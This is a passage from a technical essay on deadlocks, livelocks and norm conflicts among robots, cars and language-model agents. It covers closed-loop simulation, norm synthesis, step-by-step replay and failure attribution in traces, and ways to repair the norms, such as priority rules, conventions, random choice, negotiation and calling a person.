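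No recording of traffic can produce a deadlock in which a single new agent and the recorded vehicles each wait for one specific other. Such a deadlock needs a cycle of arrows in the wait-for graph. A recorded vehicle may stand still for a minute, but it will move off at the recorded time whatever the new agent does, so no arrow leads from it to that agent. The new agent can't form a cycle by itself. Recorded traffic can't produce a livelock with the new agent either, because a livelock requires both sides to react.

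The same limitation applies to a fixed forecast, such as the assumption that every other car will keep its present speed. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *ForSim* that many methods for checking a planned route rely on recordings or such forecasts. In a closed-loop simulation, every agent reacts to the others during the run, so influence can go both ways and form a cycle.

Making simulated traffic react realistically is difficult, however. A program that learns from recorded driving makes small errors, which lead it into situations that the recorded drivers never faced, where it makes larger ones. ForSim is a method for correcting this through further training in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Each background car generates several possible paths and tests each one in an imagined run before the simulator scores it. At every step of the run, the car replans and the method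 updates its forecast of the other cars. The car then follows the new plan closest to the path it is testing. If it always followed the most likely plan, the runs would converge on the same manoeuvre, and the less common manoeuvres, which may be the ones that cause standoffs, would disappear.

Chen and colleagues compared ForSim with RIFT, an earlier method in which only the first imagined step is reactive. Background cars trained with ForSim had 3.95 collisions per kilometre, compared with 6.83 for RIFT. These are averages over three random seeds, with spreads of 1.57 and 2.62, so the difference could be chance. They also varied how the other cars moved in the imagined runs:

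| Movement of the other cars | Collisions per km | Off-road rate | Blocking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each repeats its current action | 4.97 | 0.91 | 0 |
| One forecast at the start | 3.41 | 2.31 | 0 |
| A new forecast at every step | 3.95 | 0.34 | 0 |

Updating the forecasts kept the cars on the road better but did not produce the fewest collisions. Chen and colleagues credit it with eliminating blocking, but the blocking rate was zero in all three conditions, so the experiment gives no evidence about standoffs. Because every method's final tests in CARLA were closed-loop, the experiment measures how the cars drive after different training, not how many faults each kind of test reveals.

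The argument for closed-loop testing depends on the wait-for graph, not on these figures. Reactive traffic alone is not enough, though. In these experiments, one self-driving car met background cars running a different program. A company that plans to deploy a fleet would also have to run its own program in several cars at once. Otherwise the test would leave out encounters between cars running the same program, the kind of encounter in which the sidestepping robots fail.

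### Scenarios in which the norm matters

Even with the right partners, most encounters may not test the norm. In the passage, neither robot is ever blocked in runs that start from 70 of the 90 joint states, so those runs don't test Norm 2.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by building scenarios in which an agent that ignores the norm and takes the shortest path is certain to violate it. NormGym has 50 deliberately arbitrary norms in settings such as a café or a library. If the norm is not to leave by the bottom door, the newcomer has to sit at the bottom right, where that door is the nearest exit. If the norm puts certain seats off limits, the entrance is next to them.

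They checked this with two planning programs that were identical except that only one was given the norm. In the test runs, both reached all their goals, but the planner with the norm never broke it and the other broke it every time. With scenarios chosen at random, the second planner would sometimes have complied by chance, which would have inflated its score.

An agent could avoid every violation by standing still, so the main score, joint success, requires it to reach all its goals without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals in the familiar café but achieved joint success in only 55.3% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved joint success in 44.0% of runs when it had to work out the norm and 90.7% when the researchers told it, so most of its difficulty was in learning the norm rather than following it.

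To apply the same method to the passage, an engineer would start the robots in the same lane, heading towards each other, and vary the gap between them. Every run would then test how the robots behave under the norms when their lane is blocked.

Such a scenario can also cause a deadlock itself. Some NormGym norms limit how many agents may be in a marked zone. In tests of these norms, scripted agents occupy the zone and leave only when the newcomer reaches its edge. If a cautious newcomer stopped two cells away to wait for the zone to empty, the scripted agents would never leave, and the run would end at the 100-step limit. The score would count this as the newcomer's failure, although the script helped cause the deadlock.

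NormGym would be a poor test for standoffs between copies of one program. In each run of six to ten agents, only the newcomer uses the model under evaluation, and the rest follow scripts. An engineer could still borrow the way it builds scenarios without its scripted agents or its rule about pushing.

### Simulating one agent's attitude to its norms

Simulations can also reveal trouble between an agent and its own norms. Glaze and Inclezan built their simulator, which uses the policy language AOPL, for policymakers who want to see how differently an agent may act depending on how strictly it complies. A human controller chooses one of three modes and can change it during a run:

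- In Safe mode, the agent never breaks a norm and prefers actions that the norms explicitly permit, even if its plan gets longer.
- In Normal mode, it never breaks a norm either, but it prefers a shorter plan.
- In Risky mode, it ignores the norms and takes the shortest plan.

Their main example is a mining robot on a three-by-three grid where each location has a low, medium or high risk. The robot has to collect gold, silver and iron in that order. In Safe mode it may enter only low-risk locations, and in Normal mode it may also enter medium-risk ones. In one scenario, the Safe robot needs 14 steps because it has to detour between the gold and the silver and again on the way to the iron. The Normal robot takes a shortcut through medium-risk locations and needs 12. The Risky robot collects the silver first, crosses the dangerous centre of the grid and finishes in 7. If the controller switches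 the robot from Safe to Normal after three steps and to Risky after seven, it needs 10.

In another scenario, the silver is next to the gold but in a medium-risk location, so the Safe robot collects the gold and then waits indefinitely. This is a progress failure rather than a deadlock, because the robot's norms have made its goal unreachable and it isn't waiting for another agent. The policymaker can see this in the simulation before anyone sends a robot into a mine.

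But the simulator has only one agent. It can expose an unwelcome plan, such as a long detour or an endless wait, but not a failure that arises when agents interact. Glaze and Inclezan leave simulating several agents to future work.

In the 14-step plan, the Safe robot goes out to the silver and comes back along the same edge of the grid. If each location had room for only one robot and a second Safe robot set out while the first was returning, they could meet head-on where the only way round leads through the dangerous centre, which their norms prohibit them from entering. One would have to back up, and the norms don't determine which. The simulator would not reveal this problem, because each robot's plan would look good in it.

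### Generating norms from simulated conflicts

Researchers have also used simulations to write the norms. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) introduced IRON, a program that starts with no norms, monitors agents while they run, and adds a norm whenever it detects a conflict. Shoham and Tennenholtz's approach requires the designer to know all the states in advance, but IRON works from the conflicts it observes, so it can also handle agents that come and go.

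Riad and Golpayegani (2021), in *Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems*, explain the steps with simulated cars at a junction:

1. IRON detects a conflict, such as two cars colliding.
2. It picks one of the cars at random and looks up what that car could see one step earlier.
3. It creates a norm that prohibits any car with the same view from going ahead.
4. It keeps checking whether the norm is effective, meaning that cars which follow it rarely end up in a conflict, and necessary, meaning that cars which break it often do.
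5. It combines norms that perform well into more general ones, and splits up or deactivates those that perform badly.

For example, one norm may tell a car to stop when there are cars to its left, in front of it and to its right, all crossing from the left. Another may tell it to stop when there are such cars to its left and in front but none to its right. Since the car has to stop either way, IRON can replace both norms with one that doesn't mention the right.

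IRON can tell whether a norm is necessary only if some cars break it, because it measures how often violations cause harm. If 20 cars ignore a norm and 15 crash, 75% of violations cause harm and the norm seems worth keeping. If only one crashes, the norm may be restricting drivers for little benefit. Morales and colleagues report that IRON still finds effective norms when agents violate up to half of them.

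The norms IRON learns depend on which events it treats as conflicts. Morales and colleagues allow for traffic jams as well as collisions, but in the junction example only a collision leads to a new norm. Riad and Golpayegani point out that "stop if there is a car on your right" and "stop if there is a car on your left" each prevent a collision but together cause a deadlock, because when two cars meet at the junction, one on the other's right, both stop. IRON makes this less likely by creating a norm for only one of the colliding cars, but cars from one side always have to give way, which can delay them badly.

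Riad and Golpayegani's own method creates norms for both cars and applies only one when the norms clash. The choice is based on the combined effects on everyone, including the cars behind. In their example, four cars are queueing behind one car and one behind the other. To keep total waiting time down, the car with the shorter queue should stop. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews this method alongside other successors to IRON, including one that creates norms when agents ask for them.

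A program that counted only collisions would not correct the deadlock, because two stopped cars never collide. Both norms would appear fully effective, and as long as neither car broke its norm, the program would have no evidence that either was unnecessary. The program could detect the deadlock if it treated a standstill flagged by the progress timer as a conflict, but it would then have to respond with a norm requiring one of the cars to go, because more prohibitions would not get them moving again.

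## Watching a run and replaying it step by step

A test that only records whether the robots arrived gives the same result, "no", for two robots that sidestep forever and two that wait forever. A picture of the run shows the difference within two steps. Here each line is a step, each lane has its five rows from left to right, and a dot is an empty cell:

```
            Sidestepping                Waiting
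step   west lane   east lane     west lane   east lane
  1    . A B . .   . . . . .     . A B . .   . . . . .
  2    . . . . .   . A B . .     . A B . .   . . . . .
  3    . A B . .   . . . . .     . A B . .   . . . . .
```

Automatic detectors can also distinguish these runs, but only because somebody programmed them to. A person watching may notice a pattern nobody thought to measure. In the calculation with 400 cars and 20 remote workers, every car eventually gets an answer and drives on, so a test that checks only whether cars get through would pass. Someone watching the run on a map would see 280 of them queued at dark traffic lights.

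*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes a discovery of this kind in evacuation planning. The program simulates 12,278 people at a university's graduation ceremony, and a language model chooses where each person heads whenever that person's situation changes. Five emergency planners watched the crowd on a map. They could move exits or police, question individual agents, and go back to any earlier moment to try something else. During a simulated shooting, one planner noticed people with accessibility needs crossing the whole stadium because only one accessible exit was available. Her team had never raised this problem in its discussion exercises, and a count of people evacuated would not have revealed it.

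### What viewers miss

Nobody can watch 12,278 people closely. In their individual sessions, the planners opened an agent's details 32 times, so they inspected at most 0.3% of the crowd. One planner said the program had so many features that she sometimes forgot she could inspect agents.

Rare failures are easy to miss even with two agents. Siebinga's identical pedestrians kept changing sides in 6 runs out of 100, so someone who watched ten runs would have about a 54% chance of never seeing it. It makes sense to watch mostly runs that the detectors flag, plus a few random ones in case the detectors missed something.

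Fast playback can also hide a failure. The sidestepping robots return to the same cells every two steps, so a display that shows only every second step makes them look parked.

A viewer's expectations can also make a problem in a run harder to notice. One planner expected the crowd to follow his announcement, but people carried on toward an exit near a fire. He was frustrated at first, then recognised that his expectation was a planning bias, which he noticed only because the run didn't match it. When a run matches what a viewer expects, nothing prompts a second look. Someone who expects robots to be polite could watch A and B sidestep for quite a while and think they were giving way.

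A surprising picture may also be wrong. In the shooting scenario, the simulated people gathered in orderly groups, which one planner considered unrealistic. She questioned some of them and concluded that they were waiting for their group to agree before moving. This explanation is a useful lead, but a language model writes each agent's answer when the question is asked, and the answer may be plausible without giving the real cause. Running the scenario again without the group discussions would test her explanation.

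Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, cite warnings that simulations can make speculation look concrete and give decision-makers misplaced confidence. They recommend starting with scenarios whose results people can check against reality. For the passage, that could mean sending two real robots down it and comparing their movements with the simulated ones.

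### Replaying the two robots

A picture shows that something went wrong, but to find out why, an engineer has to go through the run step by step. This is a replay of the run that starts with A in row 1 and B in row 4 of the west lane:

| Step | Positions | What each robot saw | Norms that took effect | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A west 1, B west 4 | Both: free in front, free beside | None | A drives to west 2, B to west 3 |
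| 1 | A west 2, B west 3 | Both: occupied in front, free beside | Both: Norm 1 forbids driving on, Norm 2 requires a sidestep | A steps to east 2, B to east 3 |
| 2 | A east 2, B east 3 | Both: occupied in front, free beside | Both: Norms 1 and 2, as before | A steps to west 2, B to west 3 |
| 3 | A west 2, B west 3 | Same as step 1 | Same as step 1 | The simulator stops the run because the state has repeated |

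The simulator reports the failure at step 3, and in a real building somebody might notice it minutes later. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) points out, in a discussion of language-model agents, that the step where a failure becomes visible need not be the one that most affected the outcome. In this table, the step to look for is step 1, when Norm 1 and Norm 2 first took effect together, for both robots at once.

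This suggests that the robots are stuck because they sidestep at the same time. To test it, the engineer goes back to step 1 and makes A stay where it is for one step, changing nothing else. B moves to east 3. Each robot now has a clear lane, so at the next step A drives to west 3 and B to east 2, and they have passed each other.

Other edits help to rule out other explanations:

| Change to the run | Result |
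|---|---|
| At step 1, A waits once | they pass |
| At step 1, B waits once | they pass |
| At step 1, both wait once | the same livelock, one step later |
| At step 0, A waits once | collision in west 2 |
| At step 0, A changes lanes | they pass |

In the third row, a shared delay fails for the same reason the shared counters did. In the fourth, holding A back leaves one empty cell between the robots, which leads to the collision that the search of all 90 joint states had found.

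The last row raises the question of what counts as the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Changing A's action at step 0 does that, but it is hard to call the original action a mistake, because A's lane was clear as far as its sensors could reach and no norm required it to change lanes. Step 1 is the more useful answer for anyone repairing the norms, because the norms determined what the robots did at that step.

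Even at step 1, neither robot alone is to blame, since a different action by either one would have been enough. Zhang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that exactly one agent acts at each step. That assumption fits agents that take turns talking, but not robots that move at the same time.

### What a trace has to record

A list of positions would not have supported this diagnosis. The robots would have visited the same cells if a faulty sensor had kept reporting obstacles that weren't there, and the engineer would then have needed to replace the sensor and leave the norms alone. A useful trace contains:

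- for each step, what every agent observed, which norms took effect, what it chose to do, and what actually happened, since a wheel may slip;
- for restarting in the middle of a run, the complete joint state that the simulator stores to detect repeats;
- once per run, the starting positions, the random seed, and the exact version of every program and norm.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much missing entries matter for language-model agents. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems, using software that copied every request and reply between the agents and the model. They then used a program built on a language model to search each trace for the decisive step.

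| Contents of the trace | Correct step found |
|---|---|
| Everything | 30% |
| Without details of the task and how the system was set up | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 19% |
| Without either | 17% |

The inputs correspond to the column for what each robot saw, and leaving them out did the most damage. Chen, Wang and colleagues also examined an older collection of 184 failures that contains only the agents' outputs. They judged that in at least 21% of these cases, a developer could not reliably work out what had gone wrong.

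Recording a run takes time. If two robots block each other only when they decide within a few milliseconds of each other, writing a log could slow one of them enough to make the failure disappear. In *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017) address the related problem that rerunning a real-time program is unlikely to reproduce a bug. They store each run in a form that lets a developer step backwards through it. This technique, called omniscient debugging, already existed for languages such as Java, but there it slowed programs too much to be practical.

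*Omniscient Debugging for GOAL Agents in Eclipse (Demonstration)* describes their version, which is for programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs and goals and is built into a development tool for one such language. One likely advantage is that a debugger can record changes in beliefs and goals instead of every change in the computer's memory. Koeman and colleagues found that the same tests passed and failed with recording switched on. This is good evidence that the recording is safe to use, but it doesn't prove that each run took the same course, since a test that checks only whether two robots get past each other would give the same result whichever lanes they used.

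### Running again from the same seed

An engineer can replay a run in two ways. One is to step through the log, which contains only what was recorded at the time. The other is to run the program again from the same starting point and random seed, which lets the engineer record more detail and examine the same failure as often as necessary.

The best-known example is FoundationDB, a database that spreads its data over many machines. Its developers built a simulator of such a cluster before they built the database, according to a paper quoted in *deterministic simulation testing*. The simulator runs every machine's program in a single thread, with an artificial network, disks and clock, and it cuts connections and restarts machines at random. All the randomness comes from one number, the seed. *Correct and robust, choose both*, a guide to the database, gives the example of a run that fails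 with seed 1094093328. A developer who enters that seed gets the same breakdowns, message delays and order of events.

*Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust*, in which the company S2 describes testing its own software this way, lists four things the simulator must control: execution order, randomness, time, and contact with anything outside the simulation.

The two robots show why a seed alone isn't enough to reproduce a run. Suppose each draws a random number before acting and waits if it is below 0.1, and the seed produces 0.05 and then 0.62. If A draws first, A waits and B sidesteps. If their programs run in parallel and B happens to draw first, B waits and A sidesteps, so they pass in different lanes than before even though the seed is the same. New logging code can also change the run if it draws from the same generator, because each later number then goes to a different decision.

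Such mistakes are hard to spot by reading code, so FoundationDB's developers checked for them by running about 1% of their simulations twice with identical inputs, according to notes on the talk *testing distributed systems w deterministic simulation 2014*.

### Agents that don't repeat themselves

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same message can produce different replies. Developers can turn this randomness off, but a model on a shared server may still give different replies, because the server processes requests in groups and the size of a group can affect how the computer rounds its sums. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything the agents write afterwards may change too.

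One remedy is to store every reply from the model. During a replay, the software answers each request from the store instead of calling the model, so the run repeats exactly. But a stored reply is valid only for the request that produced it. If an engineer edits a message at step 10, the request at step 11 changes, and the software has to call the model again.

Another remedy is to save the agents' state at intervals and restart from a saved point. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, which saves a checkpoint of every agent before it processes each message. A developer can return to any message and, with or without editing it, let the agents continue in a new branch. The old branch remains available for comparison.

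AGDebugger restores an earlier state only approximately. For an agent that browses the web, it restores the address and the position on the page, but not the programs running inside the page or anything that has changed on the website. It also can't undo actions in the outside world, such as sending an email, so an engineer who wants to replay a run freely should keep the agents away from real mailboxes while testing.

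Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger with 14 people from Microsoft, where most of the tool's developers worked. The participants examined two failed runs, which were 71 and 90 messages long. In one, five agents had to find how many times a baseball player batted in 1977, but instead gave the figure for a more famous teammate.

Six participants looked for errors, once with AGDebugger and once with a version that couldn't reset messages. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything, and their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both versions. Five of the six preferred the full version.

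The other eight participants received a list of the known errors and had half an hour to steer the agents to the right answer. Only two succeeded, although the group gave the reset feature an average of 4.9 out of 5. The ratings show that developers want to edit and rerun conversations, but this part of the study had no comparison group to test whether doing so finds faults faster.

Participants also had trouble telling whether an edit had worked, because the replies varied even without one. Both people who succeeded had edited an early message. Epperson and colleagues suggest that a late edit may have little effect because the model still receives all the earlier messages. This is plausible, but two successes are little evidence.

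Developers can account for this variation by restarting from the same checkpoint several times, with and without the edit. If half of the unedited restarts succeed, one success after an edit is very weak evidence that the edit helped, but five successes in a row would happen by luck in only one of every 32 sets of five restarts. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) automates a version of this by having the agent redo one step and measuring how the distribution of final outcomes shifts. So far the paper has checked the method against artificial cases with known answers.

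### Having a program find the step

Reading traces is slow. Zhang and colleagues had three experts identify the decisive error in each of 184 failures of language-model agents. This took the experts 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per failure, and they were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their first judgments. Chen, Wang and colleagues later examined the same collection of failures.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the job to a language model, GPT-4o, in three ways. It processed the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it detected a mistake, or repeatedly selected the half of the log that it judged to contain the error. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods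 found almost none of the decisive steps.

Newer methods do better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model work out which earlier results each step used, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards along these links. In one example, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, a second agent overlooks a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appears at step 19. The links lead back to step 16, where the second agent had the correct information available but misread it.

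Deng and colleagues also reran the three older methods with current models. These are the shares of decisive steps that each method found with GLM-5.2, the model that gave DeFA its best results:

| Method | Zhang and colleagues' 184 failures | 300 failures from a newer collection |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 69.0% |
| Repeated halving | 31.5% | 64.3% |
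| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |

The first column can't be compared directly with the 14.2% from 2025, because Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores from two parts of the collection that Deng and colleagues pool. Still, getting about half of the steps right is a large improvement.

The second column probably makes the problem look easier than it is. *ReCast* (2026) explains that researchers built the newer collection, Who&When Pro, by taking successful runs and inserting a single error that made each one fail. This makes the correct answer certain, but an inserted error may stand out from the steps around it. A livelock between two agents that both follow their norms contains no such error.

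Which step counts as the decisive error also depends on the definition. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error is the invention. Chen, Wang and colleagues would choose the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then.

Rerunning the agents should help to settle such questions, but so far it has helped only a little. When Chen, Wang and colleagues let their program restart runs to test its hypotheses, its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more correct answers in 220. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step by replacing an action with the ideal one and simulating what follows, but this assumes somebody can supply the ideal action. An engineer can try every action available to a robot in the passage, but can't try every reply a language model might give,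 because the number of possible replies is unlimited.

### Asking why an agent did not do something else

A trace shows which norm an agent applied, but a reader often wants to know why the agent didn't do something that seems more sensible. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) answers such questions for agents whose norms are written in AOPL, the policy language described earlier. Each norm has a penalty for breaking it, and the agent looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty. To explain a choice, the program computes a new plan that includes the alternative and reports which norms that plan breaks.

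Their example is a program that schedules nurses. Leaving a shift short carries a penalty of 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, and ignoring a nurse's preference carries a penalty of 3. A user might ask why a nurse called Zelda has Saturday 3 February off. The program prohibits that day off, reschedules everyone, and finds a 3-point penalty because Zelda prefers Saturdays off.

Another user asks why Howard isn't on the day shift on 8 February. Forcing him onto it puts Yanni, who prefers days, on the night shift. This time there were too many combinations to search, so the program stopped early and used the latest schedule it had found. The explanation still includes the claim that every schedule would break a norm, which an unfinished search can't establish. In a survey of 12 people, nine said each explanation made sense at first reading, but five wanted more information about the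 one for Howard.

A single program makes all the decisions in this example. Applied to the robots in the passage, the method would examine one robot at a time. Suppose an engineer asks why A did not stay in the west lane at step 1. Forcing A to wait breaks Norm 2, so the explanation is that Norm 2 required a sidestep. The same explanation applies to B. Both explanations are correct, but they don't reveal the livelock, because neither robot incurs a penalty for failing to arrive.

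The engineer can learn more by forcing the alternative, as in the replay, and then continuing the run. If A waits, it incurs the penalty for breaking Norm 2, but both robots get through the passage. Norm 2 is therefore the norm to change.

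## Repairing the rules and judging the re-test

A repair to Norm 2 must get two robots past each other and still get one robot past a crate, which the old norm did well. The engineer can give one robot priority, adopt a convention, add a random choice, let the robots negotiate, or have them call a person when they stay stuck. Each option has a drawback.

### Priority and conventions

Fixed priority is the simplest repair. Suppose the new norm is "if your lane is blocked, step sideways if you are heading north, and wait if you are heading south." When A and B meet, A moves into the other lane, B waits for one step, and they pass. But a southbound robot that reaches a crate now waits forever, because its sensors detect only that the cell in front is occupied and can't tell a crate from another robot.

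The keep-right norm has the same weakness. A robot already in the right-hand lane waits when something is in front of it, so it never gets round a crate there. An engineer who reran only the failed meeting would conclude that both repairs work, so the engineer also needs to rerun the tests that the old norm passed. Sensors that distinguish crates from robots would allow an exception in either norm.

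Priority can also cause starvation. If crates closed one whole lane, southbound robots would have to back out for northbound ones, and a steady northbound stream could keep them out for good. Aoki and Rajkumar simulated cars under a similar rule, in which the map gives one direction priority on a single-track stretch. The longest delays grew with traffic because cars on the lower-priority side had to keep yielding, some of them reversing several times. Qi and colleagues point out in their work on aircraft that a fixed rule can also waste energy.

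A convention such as keeping right involves less waiting, but it works only if every agent follows it. Keep-right robots get stuck when they meet keep-left ones, and on the Austin street where three companies' robotaxis met, all three companies would have had to agree on a convention. A convention can also be unfair. In DPBench, having even-numbered and odd-numbered philosophers reach for forks on opposite sides ended the deadlocks but divided the meals unevenly.

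### Routing rules that need no coordinator

Internet operators needed a convention for thousands of networks that don't reveal their policies to one another. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) proposes one based on the contracts between networks. A customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet, while peers carry traffic between each other's customers for free. Under the paper's guideline, a network should prefer any route through a customer to any route through a peer or a provider. Operators can otherwise rank routes as they like.

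The guarantee also depends on two conditions that reflect commercial practice:

- A network tells its peers and providers only about its own routes and those of its customers.
- No network is its own provider, even indirectly through a chain of other networks.

Gao and Rexford proved that routes then settle from any starting point and in any order of updates, as long as every network keeps updating. This remains true if links or whole networks fail.

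The proof goes through the networks twice. The first pass goes up from customers to providers, and each network that can reach the destination through a customer picks its best such route. That choice depends only on its customers' choices, which have already settled. The second pass goes down from providers to customers, and the remaining networks choose among routes from their providers and peers. The providers' choices have settled by then, and peers offer only routes that settled in the first pass. Every choice therefore depends only on earlier ones, so the argument is not circular.

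The guideline rules out BAD GADGET, the ring of three networks whose routes never settle. Suppose the destination is a customer of all three. Each network then has a direct customer route, and it may prefer to go through a neighbour only if that neighbour is also its customer. For all three to do this, network 3 would have to be a customer of network 1, network 1 of network 2, and network 2 of network 3, which would make each network its own indirect provider. So at least one must be breaking the guideline. If network 3 alone starts to prefer its direct route, network 1 goes through network 3, network 2 goes direct, and the routes settle.

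This rule gives an operator less freedom to balance traffic, since it can't prefer a peer's route when the link to a customer is busy. Gao and Rexford offer a looser version that lets customer and peer routes rank equally, but it requires a further condition on which networks are peers.

Operators have a reason to comply, because they don't pay their customers to carry traffic. Compliance with the ban on circular provider relationships is also easy to check. A shared registry would need to store only the relationship between each pair of networks, and a program could quickly search it for cycles. By contrast, checking the full policies is NP-complete, as is finding a useful social law.

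Some networks will still make mistakes or behave maliciously. Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2012), in *Network-Destabilizing Attacks*, observed that in almost every known attack or misconfiguration, the router kept announcing the same false information. They showed that the usual commercial policies prevent such a router from causing endless route changes, though traffic may still go to the wrong place.

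### Random choice

The engineer could change Norm 2 to "if your lane is blocked, step sideways with probability *p*, and otherwise stay." A meeting ends when exactly one robot sidesteps. The chance that A moves and B stays is *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse is equally likely, so each round succeeds with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If both move or both stay, the robots are still face to face, and the next round has the same odds.

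| *p* | Success per round | Average rounds | Still stuck after ten rounds | Average steps to leave a crate's lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 2.7 | 0.9% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 2.7 | 0.9% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 5.6 | 14% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0% | never | 100% | 1 |

The best value for two robots is 0.5, but this doubles the time it takes to step away from a crate. An engineer who tested only with crates would choose a value near 1, which is worst for two robots. In a building with 2,000 head-on meetings a day, about two would still be unresolved after ten rounds at *p* = 0.5, compared with about 275 at *p* = 0.9. The chance that a meeting remains unresolved never reaches zero, so this repair can't guarantee a deadline.

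The robots must also draw different random numbers. If both run the same generator from the same seed, they make the same choices and stay in step as before. Random sidesteps do not fix the eight joint states that lead to a collision.

Pruekprasert and colleagues use random choice to free cars at a crossing. Once a car has detected a deadlock, it starts with a probability of 0.25 at each time step. If four cars have detected the deadlock, the chance that exactly one starts at a given step is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 42%, which is the highest that any starting probability can give. But two or more start together about 26% of the time. Two robots that sidestep together enter different cells, while two cars that start together may be heading for the same part of the crossing, so their collision avoidance has to handle the conflict. Qi and colleagues reject random disturbances for aircraft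 because they can compromise safety and don't guarantee that the conflict ends.

### Negotiation

Agents that exchange information can let the one with the easier way out give way. A-DRIVE, Aoki and Rajkumar's method for getting cars out of deadlocks, has three rules for deciding who has priority:

- Cars inside the shared stretch of road go before cars outside it.
- If all the cars are inside, the one for which backing up is hardest goes first.
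- If all the cars are outside, they draw random numbers.

Each car's calculated position is what counts. A car that has overshot its stop line because of a position error reports that it is outside, so it has to back up, as the situation requires.

A-DRIVE scores how hard it is for a car to back up by adding its distance to a passing place and the number of cars behind it, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose every ten metres counts as one point and every car behind counts as two. A car 60 metres from a passing place with two cars behind it scores 6 + 4 = 10. A lone car 30 metres from a passing place scores 3, so it backs up.

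If one of the vehicles has no radio, or its messages keep getting lost, each automated car instead waits for a time proportional to its score, plus a random amount, and then reverses. A car's sensors can detect whether there is a car behind it but not how many, so the first car now scores 6 + 2 = 8. At two seconds per point, it would wait about 16 seconds and the lone car about 6, so the lone car would reverse first.

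Aoki and Rajkumar tested A-DRIVE in a simulator that includes lost messages. Between 200 and 800 cars an hour arrived from each direction at a single-track stretch 10 to 100 metres long. In light traffic, A-DRIVE and a fixed rule that always gives one direction priority produced similar delays. As traffic increased, A-DRIVE had shorter average and worst delays than the fixed rule, which did especially badly on long stretches.

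A-DRIVE was compared only with that rule, which is a weak one because it makes a car reverse even when the car has almost reached the exit. The result doesn't show how A-DRIVE would compare with other kinds of negotiation. The simulation also assumes that passing places never fill up.

A-DRIVE might cause starvation of its own, because its score doesn't include how long a car has waited or how often it has already reversed. A lone car that meets one long queue after another could have the lower score every time.

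### Priority for whoever has waited longest

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) bases priority on waiting. Each car has a counter that goes up by one whenever it fails to make forward progress and returns to zero when it succeeds. If a lane change would conflict with another car's plan, the car with the highest count goes first, and identification numbers settle ties. A car that keeps losing builds up a higher count, so it eventually wins. The drawback is that every car must know its neighbours' counts and intentions.

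The protocol comes with a safety proof. Each car's backup plan is to brake as hard as possible until it stops, and at the start every car can do this without a collision. The protocol permits an action only if it causes no collision and leaves every car's backup plan safe. So if all the backup plans are safe at one step, they are also safe at the next, and therefore throughout the run.

Cai and colleagues also prove that every car eventually arrives, but only if traffic is sparse. If the smallest loop of road has *M* cells outside the intersections, the whole network must contain fewer than *M* − 1 cars. With a smallest loop of 40 cells, the limit is 38 cars, even if the network covers a city. Without such a limit, cars could fill a loop, as in the traffic jam that Coffman and colleagues describe, and priority would not free them.

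The proofs depend on further assumptions, including these:

- Every car follows the protocol and has the same braking and acceleration.
- Messages about intentions and counts always arrive correctly.
- Every intersection has traffic lights, and they keep cars that obey them from colliding.
- Roads have at most two lanes in each direction, and no fixed obstacle stands in a lane.

The proofs therefore do not cover a road with even a single crate in a lane. Their assumptions are demanding, but Cai and colleagues list them, so an engineer can check which ones a real street violates.

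They also ran 100 simulations on each of three maps, with more cars than the proof of arrival allows. No cars collided or deadlocked. On average, 77%, 36% and 43% of the cars on the three maps had arrived when the runs ended after 250 steps. New cars kept appearing, so some of those that hadn't arrived had only recently set out.

### Calling a person

A time limit can deal with the meetings that other repairs leave unresolved. For example, robots that sidestep at random could call a person for help after ten rounds. With 2,000 meetings a day, that person would get about two calls a day at *p* = 0.5 and about 275 at *p* = 0.9, so the building needs fewer people when the automatic repair works better.

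The drawback is that the agents now depend on those people. For robotaxis, communication delay is a small part of the problem. Waymo gives a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way for its American remote workers and 250 for those abroad. The shortage of workers was a much bigger problem in the San Francisco power cut. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. In Fortune, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, called the incident a failure of operational management, apparently not of the cars' software.

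People also make mistakes. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus. After other vehicles passed the bus, the car asked a remote worker whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly said no, and the car then illegally drove past.

### What a clean re-test shows

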